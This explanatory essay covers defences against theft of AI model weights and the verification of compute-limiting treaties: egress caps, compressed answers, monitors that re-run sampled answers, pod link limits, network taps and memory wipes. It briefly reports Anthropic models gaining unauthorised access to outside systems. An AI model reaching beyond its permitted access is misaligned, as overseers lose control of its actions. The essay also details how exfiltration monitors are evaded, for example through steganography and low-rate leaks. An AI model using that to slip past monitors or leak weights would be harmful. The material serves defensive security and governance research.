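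Counting bytes is simple, so the device can be simple too. Greenblatt suggests attaching several independent counters to the outgoing fibre with passive splitters, and building some of them with different manufacturing processes in case one kind has a hidden flaw. The counters would have no internet connection, only a screen for staff to read. The cable should be too slow to carry the weights out quickly, in case the counters fail. The building would have thick walls, shielding against radio signals, and a single entrance for people, power and data.

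Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that limiting uploads and compressing answers could, fairly cheaply, leave physical theft as the only way to get the weights, and a 60% chance that these measures would at least be a useful line of defence. These are rough guesses, and he says he is not a security expert.

### How long a theft takes

Let *W* be the size of the weights after the thief has compressed them, *E* the egress limit per day, and *s* the share of the permitted traffic that the thief controls. In *t* days the thief can send out at most *E* × *s* × *t*, so the theft takes at least

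*t* = *W* ÷ (*E* × *s*).

If the weights take up 2 TB and outbound data is capped at 1 TB a day, a thief who controls all the outbound traffic needs 2 days to steal them, and one who controls 1% of it needs 200 days. Compressing the weights to half their size would halve both times.

The operator sets *E* but can only estimate *W* and *s*. The thief could reduce *W* a lot by using the site's own chips to train a smaller imitation of the model, though this would occupy many chips for a long time and someone would probably notice. The operator can make copying harder by regularly shuffling the order of the model's neurons. The model works as before, but pieces copied before and after a shuffle don't fit together unless the thief undoes the shuffling.

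An operator has to set the cap above average traffic to allow for busy hours, and a thief can use the spare capacity to send out the weights. If the cap is 1.5 TB a day and customers use 1 TB, the thief can use the remaining 0.5 TB and take the weights in four days without affecting customers' answers. Staff would notice this less easily than a theft that used all the traffic and left customers without answers. The operator therefore also has to watch for unusual traffic below the cap.

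The cap also has to apply to all copies of the model combined. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) gives the example of 10,000 servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. If ten sites hold the same 2 TB model and each may send out 1 TB a day, a thief with access to all ten can steal the whole model in less than five hours by taking a different tenth from each.

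How useful a delay is depends on how quickly the operator reacts. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues distinguish thefts that finish before anyone can intervene, those that take days or weeks and give security staff time to respond, and those that take months or years, by which time the model may have lost its value.

### How much text leaves a data centre

Greenblatt hoped that a cap could prevent a theft, not just delay it. If a model sent out less data in its whole working life than its weights contain, the operator could set the cap too low for a thief ever to copy out all the weights.

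The argument starts from Chinchilla scaling, a rule of thumb that the best model for a given amount of computing is trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight. A company that expected its best model to write vastly more tokens than it was trained on would do better to spend more on training a better model instead. Greenblatt therefore expected a top model to write at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens as it was trained on, and perhaps far fewer. The number of tokens written might then be close to the number of weights. Users' prompts don't count towards outbound data because they only travel inwards.

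Greenblatt considered a hypothetical GPT-6 with 100 TB of weights that writes a short book for every person on Earth, or 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens in total. If compression reduced each token to 0.1 bits, the books would fit into 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights.

Informal estimates from 2026 are much less favourable. They suggest that a frontier data centre may send out 1 to 10 TB of text a day, and that a frontier model's weights are about the same size. These figures are very rough, because companies seldom publish how many tokens their models write as opposed to read. But if they are even roughly right, a model's daily output may match its size. At 1 TB a day, a 2 TB model would send out 90 times its size in six months, and an egress limit that allowed all this text through would delay a theft by only two days.

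Greenblatt's forecast of the amount of text was reasonable. At two bytes per token, 1 TB a day comes to about 0.9 × 10¹⁴ tokens in six months, and a later addition to the post suggested 2 × 10¹⁴. The weights differ more, taking up a tenth to a hundredth of the 100 TB in the example. Greenblatt had warned that more efficient algorithms could make them smaller.

Keeping six months of outbound text smaller than the model weights depends on compression. At 0.1 bits per token, the text would shrink from 180 TB to about 1.1 TB, which is less than the 2 TB of weights.

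### Compressing honest answers

Greenblatt's compression scheme divides the service between two sites. The outer site deals with customers and holds only a weaker model, whose theft the operator could tolerate. The inner site holds the strong model and a copy of the weaker one.

1. The outer site passes a customer's question to the inner site.
2. The strong model writes an answer.
3. The inner site encodes the answer using the weak model's predictions of each next token, and sends the code out through the capped link.
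4. The outer site uses its own copy of the weak model to turn the code back into the answer.

The encoding method, arithmetic coding, uses few bits for tokens to which the weak model assigns a high probability. A token with probability *p* takes about log₂(1 ÷ *p*) bits. That is about 10 bits for a probability of 0.1%, 1 bit for 50%, and about 0.014 bits for 99%. Without compression, each token takes about 16 bits.

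In a small experiment for Greenblatt's post, Fabien Roger compressed text to less than 1 bit per token. Greenblatt thought 0.1 bits was unlikely without further measures, such as training the strong model to write more predictably. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested several compression methods. The table applies their results to a site that holds 2 TB of weights and sends out 1 TB of text a day, assuming the thief controls all the traffic.

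| Method | Size after compression | Cap needed per day | Minimum theft time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 100% | 1 TB | 2 days |
| Coding with a general weak model | 18% | 180 GB | 11 days |
| Coding with a weak model adapted to the topic | 9–10% | 90–100 GB | 20–22 days |
| Shortening the answer, then coding it | 3–4% | 34–39 GB | 51–59 days |
| Ten yes/no answers | 0.06–0.4% | 0.6–4 GB | 500–3,300 days |

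The two coding results come from real conversations between people and chatbots. Customers would receive exactly the text that the strong model wrote. For the better result, the researchers trained a small add-on to the weak model for each of ten topics, such as programming and creative writing. A program that chose the add-on from the customer's question alone did almost as well as one that was given the right topic.

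Researchers asked Claude Opus, Anthropic's large model, to rewrite its solutions to competition maths problems as briefly as possible. The rewritten text was about four times shorter but harder to predict and therefore harder to compress, so the amount of data fell by only about half. The researchers checked that the solutions were still accurate, but not that the explanations were still clear. A customer who wants a letter or a story may also not want the shortest version.

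The last row is much less reliable than it looks. Claude Haiku, a smaller model, attempts a problem and asks ten yes/no questions about its own solution. Opus answers them, and Haiku revises its attempt. Only the ten answers have to leave the inner site, because that site can run its own copy of Haiku to generate the same questions. Depending on the test, Haiku then solved between 7% and 72% of the problems that it had failed and Opus had solved.

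Most of that improvement came from Haiku checking its own work. On a set of school maths problems, Haiku recovered 23% with Opus's answers to its questions and 19% with its own. On the competition problems, it recovered 7% with Opus's answers and 11% with its own. Opus could also see the correct solution while it answered, which wouldn't be possible in a real service. Even if ten bits could replace 30% of all answers and topic coding handled the rest, the average size would still be about 6%.

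The measurements therefore support roughly a tenfold reduction for ordinary conversation, to about 1.5 bits per token. That is fifteen times Greenblatt's optimistic figure, and six months of text would still fill 16 TB. A tenfold lower cap gives security staff about three weeks instead of two days, but it doesn't make the theft impossible.

The two sites also have to calculate exactly the same probabilities, which is difficult in practice because AI chips often produce slightly different results for the same calculation. One small difference can make the rest of an answer impossible to decode.

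### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

A thief who isn't in a hurry can try to go unnoticed by using less of the traffic. The crudest method is to send the weights to an accomplice as text full of numbers. Karvonen's *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024) proposes using a small language model to measure how surprising each outgoing text is (its perplexity), and blocking or flagging texts that don't resemble natural language. Even if the filter missed 1 GB a day, stealing 2 TB would take 2,000 days.

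A thief can get past this filter by hiding data in natural text, a technique called steganography. Where the model could equally well write "large" or "big", the hacked server chooses "large" to send a 0 and "big" to send a 1. The answer reads normally, but an accomplice who knows the scheme can recover the bits.

A perplexity filter would probably miss stolen weights if it checked text after Greenblatt's compression had been decoded, although Karvonen expected the two methods to work together. A thief could replace the compressed answers with compressed weights, which look like random bits. When the outer site decodes random bits with the weak model, it gets fluent text of the kind that model would write. The customer would then receive a poorer answer than the strong model's.

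### Re-running a sample of answers

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues propose a check that doesn't depend on whether the text looks natural. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one using random numbers. Those numbers come from a starting number called a seed, so anyone with the same model, question and seed should get the same answer.

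1. A trusted machine logs every question, answer and seed.
2. A separate verification server picks logged answers at random.
3. It runs them through a trusted copy of the model and checks whether the seed should have produced each token.
4. Security staff investigate answers with too many unexplained differences.

Checking an answer takes less server time than writing it, because the server can process all the tokens at once instead of one after another. Only a small number of answers need to be checked. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

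Honest answers don't match perfectly, because of the same small differences in calculation that make compression difficult. In the experiments, these differences made more than one token possible about 2% of the time. A thief who wants to avoid detection can hide data only at those points, because a substituted token would stand out anywhere else.

The researchers calculated that with Qwen3-30B, the largest model they tested, undetected text could carry less than 0.5% of the data that unchecked text could. At 1 TB of text a day, stealing 2 TB of weights would take at least 400 days instead of 2. The calculation doesn't assume any particular hiding method, which makes it stronger than a test against a few known attacks.

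This gain and the gain from compression don't multiply. The amount of hidden data depends on how many tokens customers receive, and compression doesn't change that number. With both defences and topic coding, a thief who doesn't care about discovery needs about three weeks, and one who wants to stay hidden needs 400 days. Shortening the answers helps in both cases because it removes tokens.

The result depends on several conditions:

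- The verification server is honest, and has its own strict egress limit because it also holds the weights. It needs to send out little more than its verdicts.
- The log is complete, and nobody can alter it.
- The thief can't predict which answers the server will check.
- The thief can't choose the seeds. Otherwise the hacked server could try seeds until the honest answer happened to contain the right hidden bits, and every token would pass.
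- No data leaves by another route, such as the timing of messages.

The false-alarm rate is less clear. The paper's abstract puts it below 1%, but its main text gives 0.01%. If the rate applies to each token, an honest 500-token answer would trigger a false alarm about 5% of the time at 0.01% and almost always at 1%.

### A test against two attacks

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), a follow-up to the 2025 method, shows how much the rule for turning suspicious tokens into an alarm matters. The 2025 method labels a token "suspicious" if the seed probably didn't produce it, and "dangerous" if the model also ranked it low, but it doesn't specify how to combine these labels over time. The follow-up tests the simplest rule, which is to raise an alarm at the first dangerous token.

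On all four models, the rule missed every attack by a thief who didn't know the seeds, and it raised an alarm on every stream of 250 honest answers. The thief used only tokens that the model ranked highly, which the rule classed as suspicious but never as dangerous. Small calculation differences sometimes produced dangerous tokens in honest answers. On Qwen3-30B, the hidden data came to 0.12 bits per token, about 0.7% of what a token can carry. That exceeds the 0.5% limit, which therefore seems to hold only if the operator also acts on suspicious tokens.

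Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead combine weak evidence from many answers. They first measure how often honest answers contain a wrong token where the choice shouldn't have been close. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1, rises after each answer with such a token and can fall after each answer without one. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. If future traffic resembles the honest sample, the chance that the monitor ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%. The operator has to repeat the measurements after changing the model or its software, and possibly when customers start asking different kinds of questions.

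With this method, the monitor detected every attack by a thief who didn't know the seeds, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. A thief who knows the seeds is harder to catch, because the hacked server can identify where the choice between tokens is close and change tokens only there. The monitor always detected such a leak at 0.026 bits per token on another model, Qwen3-32B, but on Qwen3-30B it never detected one at 0.030 bits per token within 250 answers.

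At that rate, 1 TB of text a day would carry about 1.9 GB of hidden data, and stealing 2 TB would take almost three years. That is probably slow enough to protect the weights, and a longer test might have detected the leak. But leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each.

### Who uses egress limits

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 security measures for its model Claude Opus 4. It said that the size of the weights gives the defender an advantage, and that its systems could detect a theft from the unusual traffic and block it. It expects eventually to set the bandwidth limits so low that even a thief who had broken deep into its systems would find it very difficult to finish copying out the weights before being detected. Setting the limits also forced the company to work out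 what data was leaving its systems and why, which it says improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists the controls first among its notable protections for weights and says they make stealing "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. Neither document says how much data may leave per day, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote the compression paper and both papers on re-running answers, but this doesn't show that the company uses those methods.

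The report also says the protections aren't meant to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, a few groups with similar resources, or sophisticated insiders. RAND's 2024 report on securing weights defines five security levels, and the highest requires a system that could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues aim higher than Anthropic's stated protections. They want to help companies reach the fourth level, which covers those attackers' standard operations, and to lay the groundwork for the fifth.

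A developer could set a much lower cap for a model that it doesn't sell, because a model without outside customers has little text to send out. Anthropic, for example, has no plans to release an internal model that appears to be more powerful than its best public one, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Greenblatt suggested giving researchers computers beside the data centre so that their results could also stay inside. The original hope, a cap too low for the weights to be stolen, is still realistic for an internal model.

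### What a cap doesn't stop

A thief could get around a cap on outbound data by carrying the weights out on a drive, since one that fits in a pocket can hold 2 TB. Greenblatt would search everyone who leaves and have maintenance staff work in groups of five who watch one another. He considers it a big win if a thief has to steal the weights this way, because a hacker abroad would then need someone inside the building.

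A second cable, a backup at another site or a maintenance connection can bypass the cap if it isn't metered, and operators can overlook such links. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a configuration error in another company's test environment let them reach the internet. No weights were reported stolen, but a cap on Anthropic's own data centres would have had no effect on that connection.

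A cap on outbound data does little to protect small secrets. A limit of 1 TB a day allows almost 12 megabytes a second, so ten megabytes of source code describing how to train the model could leave in less than a second, as could many passwords and keys. A company that adapts a public model with a small set of private weights, perhaps 200 megabytes, would lose them in about 17 seconds.

A hacker who controls the servers can run the model there without its usual safeguards and take only the answers. Greenblatt considers this much less bad than losing the weights, but still potentially a huge problem. The operator can end it by regaining control of the servers.

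A competitor can imitate a model by buying its answers and training another model on them, a method called distillation. The copy will usually be weaker, but making it requires none of the original weights. A billion tokens of answers take up about 2 gigabytes, or 0.2% of a day's traffic at 1 TB per day. Re-running the model to check those answers wouldn't expose the imitator either, because they are exactly what the model should have written.

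## Limiting the links between chips to rule out large training runs

A model's weights take up far more data than the text it writes, so an egress limit can slow the theft of weights. The same difference could help a Verifier rule out large training runs without seeing any code. Kulp and colleagues proposed in 2024 that manufacturers build AI chips into fixed sets, with fast connections within each set and slow connections to anything outside. Scher and Thiergart adapted the idea to chips already in use. They would divide a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips, and install networking equipment that gives each pod only a low-bandwidth link to the outside. A pod could still be used to answer users' requests, but it would contribute very little to a larger training run. The Verifier would only need to make sure that the link's bandwidth stays low, whereas workload classification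 requires it to recognise training.

### Why training needs a fast link

In ordinary large-scale training, each pod has its own copy of the model, and the pods combine their updates after every step. An update contains a change to every weight, so it is about as large as the model. In inference, only questions and answers cross the link, at about two bytes per token.

Scher and Thiergart compared the bandwidth needed for training and inference with Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights. Meta trained it mostly with pods of 128 H100s. A step took about 6.2 seconds and an update is about 810 GB, so each pod needed roughly 131 GB per second in each direction. For inference, they estimate that the same pod would take in at most 85 KB of tokens per second and send out about 17 KB. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth.

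Suppose a Prover wants to train a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, and every pod has a link of 1 MB per second. One exchange takes

2 TB ÷ 1 MB per second = 2 million seconds ≈ 23 days.

With Llama's pods and the same amount of text per step, computing each step would take about 15 seconds. The chips would then wait 23 days before starting the next one. Scher and Thiergart suggest a lower limit of 1 megabit per second, an eighth of the speed in this example. Each exchange would then take 185 days.

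Such a low limit could also hamper honest operators. Chatbots usually stream answers one token at a time, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the formatting around each token takes about 200 bytes. If a pod writes 8,000 tokens per second, the formatting alone takes 1.6 MB per second, so the operator would have to add it outside the pod. The inference figures are uncertain because they come from a 16-chip system. If newer software wrote 30 times as many tokens, the tokens alone, without formatting, would need about 500 KB per second. That fits through the link in the example but is four times the proposed limit. Images and video need even more bandwidth, and Scher and Thiergart suggest letting only certain pods produce them, under extra oversight.

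Loading a model is a bigger problem, because Llama would take 75 days to load at 1 megabit per second. One proposed solution is a physical switch that allows a connection at normal speed, such as 400 gigabits per second, perhaps once every 48 hours. But a 2 TB update takes only 40 seconds at that speed, so a Prover could use these periods to exchange updates. Making the fast connection work only inwards would prevent this.

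### Training with fewer exchanges

These calculations assume that the pods exchange updates after every step. DiLoCo, a training method from Google DeepMind, lets them do so much less often:

1. Every pod starts with the same weights, *θ*₀.
2. Each pod *m* trains alone on its own data for *H* steps and ends up with different weights, *θ*ₘ.
3. Each pod sends out the difference, *θ*₀ − *θ*ₘ.
4. A server averages the differences over all *M* pods: Δ = (1 ÷ *M*) × Σ(*θ*₀ − *θ*ₘ).
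5. The server uses Δ to update the shared weights, with some momentum from earlier rounds, and sends them back.

This reduces the traffic by a factor of *H*, but the copies drift apart while they train separately. In early tests that Scher and Thiergart cite, 500 steps between exchanges worked about as well as ordinary training for a model with 150 million weights. For a model with 1.1 billion weights, the results were slightly worse than ordinary training with 125 steps between exchanges, and worse still with 500.

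Later versions remove other obstacles. Streaming DiLoCo divides the weights into fragments and sends them at different times while the chips keep computing, so the link never has to carry the whole model at once. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, also lets the groups of chips train without waiting for one another. The largest model in the paper had 9 billion weights. In the longest run, eight groups trained a 5-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. That model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, against 70.1 for ordinary training. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) goes further and lets the copies of the model stay slightly different after each exchange.

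Other work reports larger reductions in traffic. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) cites reductions of up to 500 times and models of up to 10 billion weights, but notes that researchers have seldom tested how well such models do specific tasks after fine-tuning. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) also compressed what the machines send, reducing traffic by up to 3,000 times compared with ordinary training.

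The table applies these savings to a trillion-weight model that would take 90 days to train with unrestricted links. It assumes that the pods compute while they exchange data and that the savings don't make the model worse.

| Reduction in traffic | Basis | Time at 1 MB per second | Time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 32,000 years | 260,000 years |
| 500 times | DiLoCo | 65 years | 520 years |
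| 3,000 times | DiLoCo with compression | 11 years | 86 years |
| 10,000 times | Scher and Thiergart's allowance | 3 years | 26 years |
| 50,000 times | 500 steps between exchanges and 100-fold compression | 8 months | 5 years |

The last two rows are guesses about what a Prover could achieve by combining methods. Scher and Thiergart got 10,000 by multiplying a hundredfold reduction in exchanges by a hundredfold compression, although the compression result came from fine-tuning. With that compression, the 23-day exchange in the example shrinks to 5.6 hours. To keep the chips busy during that exchange, each pod would have to train alone for about 1,300 steps. At 1 megabit per second, that rises to over 10,000 steps.

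A limit of 1 MB per second therefore looks too generous against a patient state, while 1 megabit per second still leaves a reasonable margin. It is unclear how long that margin will last. The test models were about a hundred times smaller than the one in the example. Google's main tests used eight groups, whereas a site with 100,000 chips would have about 780 pods. But Google's researchers found that their method compares better with ordinary training as models grow.

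*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that progress in distributed training may quickly make such limits ineffective. Scher and Thiergart expect updates to remain much larger than tokens, though they accept that the limit may have to change. If operators compressed answers tenfold, as researchers have done to protect weights from theft, the Verifier could lower the outward limit by a similar factor without slowing the service. It couldn't lower the limit indefinitely, because users still need their answers.

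A Prover could also divide the model's layers among the pods, which would then send each other intermediate results for each token instead of updates to every weight. In Scher and Thiergart's example, these results are 10 KB per token, so a link of 1 megabit per second carries only 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 if the results are compressed a hundredfold. Llama's training processed about 2.6 million tokens per second, roughly 2,000 times the compressed rate.

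### What the pods can still train

A pod of 128 H100s, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, can do about 4 × 10²³ operations in 90 days. It would take about six years to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Faster chips would shorten that time, and better algorithms could make a smaller run dangerous, so the Verifier might have to shrink the pods.

Fine-tuning requires much less computing than a large training run. A pod in Llama's training processed about 21,000 tokens per second, so it could fine-tune the model on a billion tokens in about 13 hours. Link limits therefore can't enforce a rule against, for example, removing a model's safeguards. They also may not confine fine-tuning to one pod, because with low-rank adaptation the pods exchange only the added weights. If these take up 200 MB, they pass through a 1 MB-per-second link in 200 seconds.

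Some reinforcement learning can also continue across pods, because the model's attempts at a problem are text, which is small enough to send over a low-bandwidth link. Many pods can generate attempts and send them to one pod that updates the weights. The generating pods could load the new weights during the fast period every 48 hours. Their attempts would then come from a model up to two days old, which probably makes learning less efficient but doesn't prevent it.

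The updating pod is then the bottleneck. If generating attempts takes 80% of the chip-hours, one updating pod can keep only four others busy, and the run uses 640 chips. If generating attempts takes 99%, the updating pod can keep 99 others busy, and the run uses 12,800 chips. Scher and Thiergart see a similar problem with models that learn from text written by other models. If writing that text becomes most of the computation in training, link limits won't slow most of the work.

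Much smaller pods could restrict inference too. Llama's 810 GB of weights don't fit in the memory of a server with eight H100s, so a site with four-chip pods couldn't run the model efficiently at that precision. But such a rule would also stop permitted uses of large models.

### Checking the wiring

An inspector can check a link limit by looking at cables and the position of a switch. Scher and Thiergart would combine surprise inspections with security cameras and monitor the supply of approved equipment, in case someone has altered it to run faster. Hardware that can't exceed a fixed rate is safer than a software setting, which the Prover could change between visits. Standard Ethernet is too fast because it usually carries at least 1 gigabit (125 MB) per second, and with the 10,000-fold saving, a pod needs only 13 MB per second to train at full speed.

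A hidden radio could also provide enough capacity, since a link as fast as a 5G phone's carries 500 megabits, or about 62 MB, per second. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. They rate the whole scheme as highly feasible and think engineers could have it ready in under two years. Owners can also reverse it easily by swapping the networking equipment, which might make states more willing to sign an agreement but also lets them leave one quickly.

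*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes ways to build the limit into the chips. Chips could be linked only within fixed sets, but this makes broken chips harder to replace. Alternatively, chips could use secret keys to identify one another and enforce a cap on group size that a regulator can adjust.

With either approach, a Prover could evade the limits through a single unauthorized connection between pods. A pod can first combine the updates from all its chips, so one compromised device could carry the result to other pods. A hidden cable would do the same for pods separated by networking equipment. Inspectors therefore can't rely on checking a small sample of the connections in each pod.

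### Network taps

The Verifier can also install a network tap, a device that copies the data passing through a cable. Low bandwidth makes the copied data easy to store. At 1 MB per second, a pod sends out at most 86 GB a day, so 90 days of traffic would fit on an 8 TB drive. If the Prover can disguise compressed updates as answers, the Verifier has to check the contents of some of the data as well as count the bytes.

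Cankaya and colleagues designed a way to do this for a whole data centre. Their device calculates a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if the data changes. The Verifier receives only the hashes, and the Prover has to keep the data. Later, the Verifier picks hashes at random, and the Prover has to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the declared work. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one. The device also rewrites parts of the traffic where a Prover could hide messages, such as the timing and some addressing information.

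The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. The device would make it harder to send out the results of hidden work, but it wouldn't detect the work itself. Someone would still have to search the building for secret communication devices.

Taps inside a pod could reveal more, but they are much harder to build. According to Baker and colleagues, the strongest version would record everything each chip exchanges with other chips or with its memory. These connections carry terabytes per second. NVIDIA's NVLink, which connects chips, is proprietary, and the memory sits in the same package as the chip, so there is no ordinary cable to tap. Manufacturers would have to redesign this equipment. Connections between servers are slower, at around 100 GB per second, and easier to modify, but tapping them would capture only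 part of the evidence.

Even one of these slower taps would fill a 1 TB drive in about 10 seconds, so it would have to record random samples or process the data immediately. The Verifier might also need keys to decrypt the data. Baker and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to tell from such data whether the chips ran only the declared program.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes placing taps around pods of a few hundred chips for inference, so that the fastest traffic stays inside the pods. For permitted training, the taps might have to surround the whole cluster because the updates between pods are large. An agreement that allows some large training runs would therefore need a different arrangement at the sites that run them.

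### Proving that memory has been overwritten

A tap at the edge of a pod doesn't show what the chips keep in memory. A hidden training run has to store its weights from one day to the next, so the Verifier could interrupt it by making the Prover overwrite the memory. Over a 1 MB-per-second link, the Prover could move only 86 GB out of the pod in a day, far too little to save a 2 TB model elsewhere.

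samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes early tests of this idea by the engineering company Amodo Design. The Verifier sends a starting number, from which the machine calculates enough random-looking data to fill its memory. The Verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer. In that time, the test processor could perform about 41,000 steps of the calculation, but recreating a missing value would take at least 65,536. A correct answer on time therefore shows that the machine had stored the value, which leaves little room for anything else.

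The researchers tried the full procedure on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and overwrote more than 1.9 GB of its 2 GB of working memory. They estimate from speed tests on larger machines that the procedure would take 43 minutes on a server tray with NVIDIA's GB200 chips. Overwriting the tray's disks could take more than 24 hours because they write slowly. The method would therefore be far more practical if operators kept disks outside the pods.

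The time limit stops a machine from recalculating the answers, but a neighbouring server could easily supply them within a millisecond. To prevent this, the Verifier would have to disconnect each machine or wipe the whole pod at once. Cankaya suggests measuring much shorter delays to distinguish one server's memory from another's, but knows of no demonstration that this works. A wipe also has to leave some software in place to run the machine. samdorey expects this software to take up less than a gigabyte, which is too little for a frontier model but enough to hide a 200 MB set of fine-tuned weights.

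## Using the measurements together to check one agreement

A memory wipe or a network tap is useful only on machines the Verifier can reach, and a state that wants to cheat may use other machines. The Verifier therefore needs to know what could go undetected even with all the measurements combined.

Suppose two rival states agree that neither will use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model. Inference and smaller training runs stay legal. Each state declares what AI chips it has, where they are and what they run, and lets the other install instruments and send inspectors.

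*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a full draft of such a treaty, led by the United States and China and stricter than the example. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, requires approval for those above 10²², and allows no group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored sites. Four of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* set a limit on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The lower the limit, the fewer chips are needed to violate it. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, about 320 H100s could exceed 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, and about 3,200 could exceed 10²⁵. Exceeding 10²⁷ in that time would take more than 320,000.

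In the example, one state cheats by training on 5,000 H100s for 90 days, a total of 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. It could use 5,000 of the 100,000 chips at a declared site, put 5,000 diverted chips in a hidden building, or divide them among twenty small sites.

### RAND's division of the task

Baker and colleagues divide verification into three questions. Did the declared work happen as declared, and did it follow the rules? Did the chips at known sites do anything else? Does the Prover have chips at sites that the Verifier doesn't know about?

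The six proposed layers of verification are security features built into the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. A complete layer has to answer all three questions, which physical measurements can't do alone. Power meters, for example, only help to find extra work at known sites. To complete that layer, the Verifier also has to re-run samples of the declared work and trace chips from the factory.

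Baker and colleagues list satellite images among 15 supplementary methods, not as a layer. A supplementary method is one that can't fully answer any of the questions or that a Prover could clearly evade. Workload classification is also on the list, because knowing that a chip was training doesn't show which model it trained. Supplementary methods can still force a cheat to take other risks. For example, a state that builds under water to avoid satellites may have to hire one of the few companies with the experience, and someone there could reveal the project.

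### Secret training at a declared site

The declared site draws about 120 megawatts. The state says that all 100,000 chips are answering users' questions, but 5,000 are training a model.

Reply delays wouldn't reveal this, because every chip is where it should be. A satellite would show a working data centre of the declared size. A meter would record the electricity, but the Verifier probably couldn't separate the hidden work from the declared work. The hidden work makes up 5% of the site's computing, and even the lowest limit that Kimpson and colleagues calculated for an A100 would allow 5.9% to go undetected.

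The pattern of power use might reveal more. Jensen and colleagues estimate that a chip's power draw falls by about 560 watts when it stops computing to exchange results. If 5,000 chips did this at the same time, the site's load would swing by 2.8 megawatts, or about 2%. A fast meter might detect that swing, but a battery or filler calculations could hide it.

Link limits would work much better. The 5,000 chips would occupy about 39 pods, and with links of 1 megabit per second the run would probably take years. A cap on the site's outbound data would add little, because the state could run the finished model on the site and send out only its answers.

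The state would do better to hide the run at a site that has permission to train smaller models, since that site needs fast links. The Verifier has to rely on compute accounting there, and must explain about 97% of the chip-hours to rule out a 90-day violation. Nobody has shown that this is possible at a real site. Negotiators could make the accounting easier by confining legal training to smaller sites. If a site has 10,000 chips and 5% of its chip-hours are unexplained, those hours come to 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, less than a sixth of the limit.

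### One hidden building

If the state puts 5,000 diverted chips in an undeclared building, the Verifier has no meter or link limit there. It has to notice either the building or the missing chips.

The building draws about 6 megawatts, which Scher and Thiergart compare to the consumption of 5,500 American homes. They consider that too little to be a useful sign of a secret data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* describes Joshua Clymer's test of a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. Cooling explains part of the difference. A site with 10,000 H100s fits on about 2,000 square metres and usually has cooling towers, which are rare on buildings that small. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. A state that disguised its building would be even harder to catch.

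*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a more extreme way to hide a training run, by putting 100,000 H100s under the sea. Teague and colleagues expect satellites could detect the heat only in shallow, calm water. Construction would be easier to notice, because only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which need similar pressure vessels, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cable. They think a state would more likely build underground or disguise the site as another kind of industry.

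The missing chips are a better clue. If the state has registered a million chips, about 4,500 would break each year, so another 5,000 that stopped responding would more than double the total. The state could avoid this jump by diverting a few hundred chips a year from many owners, by answering with copied keys, or by using chips that it never registered.

### Twenty small sites

Each of the twenty sites has 250 chips and draws about 300 kilowatts. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container without any noticeable external cooling. They draw about as much power as a mid-sized commercial customer, and there are millions of such customers. Neither heat nor electricity would give the Verifier a list of suspicious buildings short enough to search.

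The state loses some efficiency because the sites can exchange data only infrequently, over slow links, during training. Scher and Thiergart argue that a state could easily afford to divide even 100,000 H100s this way if it cost 30% more than training in one place. Under the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s, the state would need more than 300 hiding places for its 5,000 chips. More people would then be in a position to talk, but the Verifier's instruments would be even less likely to find any one site.

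### Tracking chips instead of buildings

For both hidden schemes, the Verifier's best physical evidence is that chips are missing from where they should be. This supports Scher and Thiergart's argument for tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. A search, they argue, would cover many irrelevant buildings, including some that run classified government networks, because more than 80% of data centres' electricity went to work other than AI when they wrote in 2024. Inspectors who got inside would look for AI chips anyway. The supply of chips is also easier to watch, because fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor the construction of data centres.

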